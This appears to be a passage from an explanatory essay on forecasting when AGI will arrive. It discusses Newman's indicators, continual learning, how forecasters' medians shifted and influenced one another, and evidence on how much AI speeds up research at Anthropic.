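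*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025 by Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, lists signs of how soon AGI might arrive. Newman defined AGI as AI that could replace people at lower cost in more than 95 per cent of economic activity. He is one of the few forecasters who explicitly base their date on a number of breakthroughs. He thought that the two years from GPT-4 to o3 had brought one major breakthrough, reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, and that AGI needed at least several more. He therefore expected AGI to take at least twice as long, or four more years, and so not to arrive before the end of 2028 unless the field was very lucky.

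If AGI was three or four years away, Newman expected at least one breakthrough a year as big as reasoning models, preferably one that made continual learning possible. He also expected rapid progress in reasoning, agents that people used for longer and longer tasks, better resistance to trickery, and fast-growing spending on data centres. He expected many of these signs to appear in 2025 and nearly all in 2026. On a slow path, breakthroughs would come every few years, and AI would remain best at self-contained problems with clear answers.

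By December 2026, several of the signs of rapid progress were clear, especially in reasoning, long tasks and spending. Breakthroughs are harder to find. Alexander's list from May 2026 ends with the reasoning models of 2024, and continual learning remains unsolved. Newman had treated the two kinds of sign as going together, but AI has improved at about the pace of his fast scenario without the new ideas he thought it would need. Perhaps it needed fewer than he believed. It is also possible that a breakthrough from 2025 or 2026 hasn't been recognised yet, or that the remaining problems are the ones that need new ideas, in which case the slower progress is still to come.

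In an AI Futures Project discussion around New Year 2026, Kokotajlo made a rare forecast about a single missing piece, continual learning. He said it would probably come shortly before AGI and guessed that it would be mostly solved by January 2029 or 2030. He thought some Anthropic employees were probably wrong to say it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. If he is right about the order, solving continual learning would be close to the sign that Yudkowsky said would never come. But people would first have to agree that it was solved, and the success of note-taking as a substitute has already made agreement harder.

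### Why a forecast can narrow without new knowledge

A forecast can seem to show a change of mind when only the question has changed. Kokotajlo's biggest change came in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, when his median fell from about 2050 to 2030. However, the 2050 figure is a later reconstruction from his 40 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2030 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to assume in future forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That assumption makes the dates earlier and removes some of the uncertainty about politics, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

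Forecasters also copy each other. Lifland thinks his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he spent a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. In August 2026 Kokotajlo adjusted one of his estimates towards those of Lifland and another researcher, and the April update had given a little weight to the beliefs of staff at AI companies. Deferring to well-informed people can improve a forecast, but agreement among ten people who defer to one another is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who worked separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. The methods differ, but the people who use them read the same news and much of the same commentary.

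Saying that AGI is near helps company leaders raise money, but they also see new models first. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic, and AI experts had also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years were off by the same factor, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, but nobody knows whether an error measured over months carries over to years.

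Forecasters are sometimes too confident. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would replace a company's programmers in three ways, using time horizons, how much AI speeds up coding, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, and the forecasters said they felt "somewhat more confident". But they acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choice of settings. Halstead thought his model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70 per cent chance by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

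Less than three months later, the forecasters calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's range was wide, and a figure near the bottom would have been much less surprising. But if the central estimate is right, the forecasters had become more confident because the three methods agreed, just before evidence arrived that was outside almost everything they expected.

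One of the project's authors had said that something like this could happen. At New Year, a reader asked whether another year of data should make the forecast more certain. The author answered that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that it "could easily go up". If AGI looked nearer or about as far away as before, the author expected to become slightly more confident. If it looked further away, the remaining probability would spread over many more years, because computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly later.
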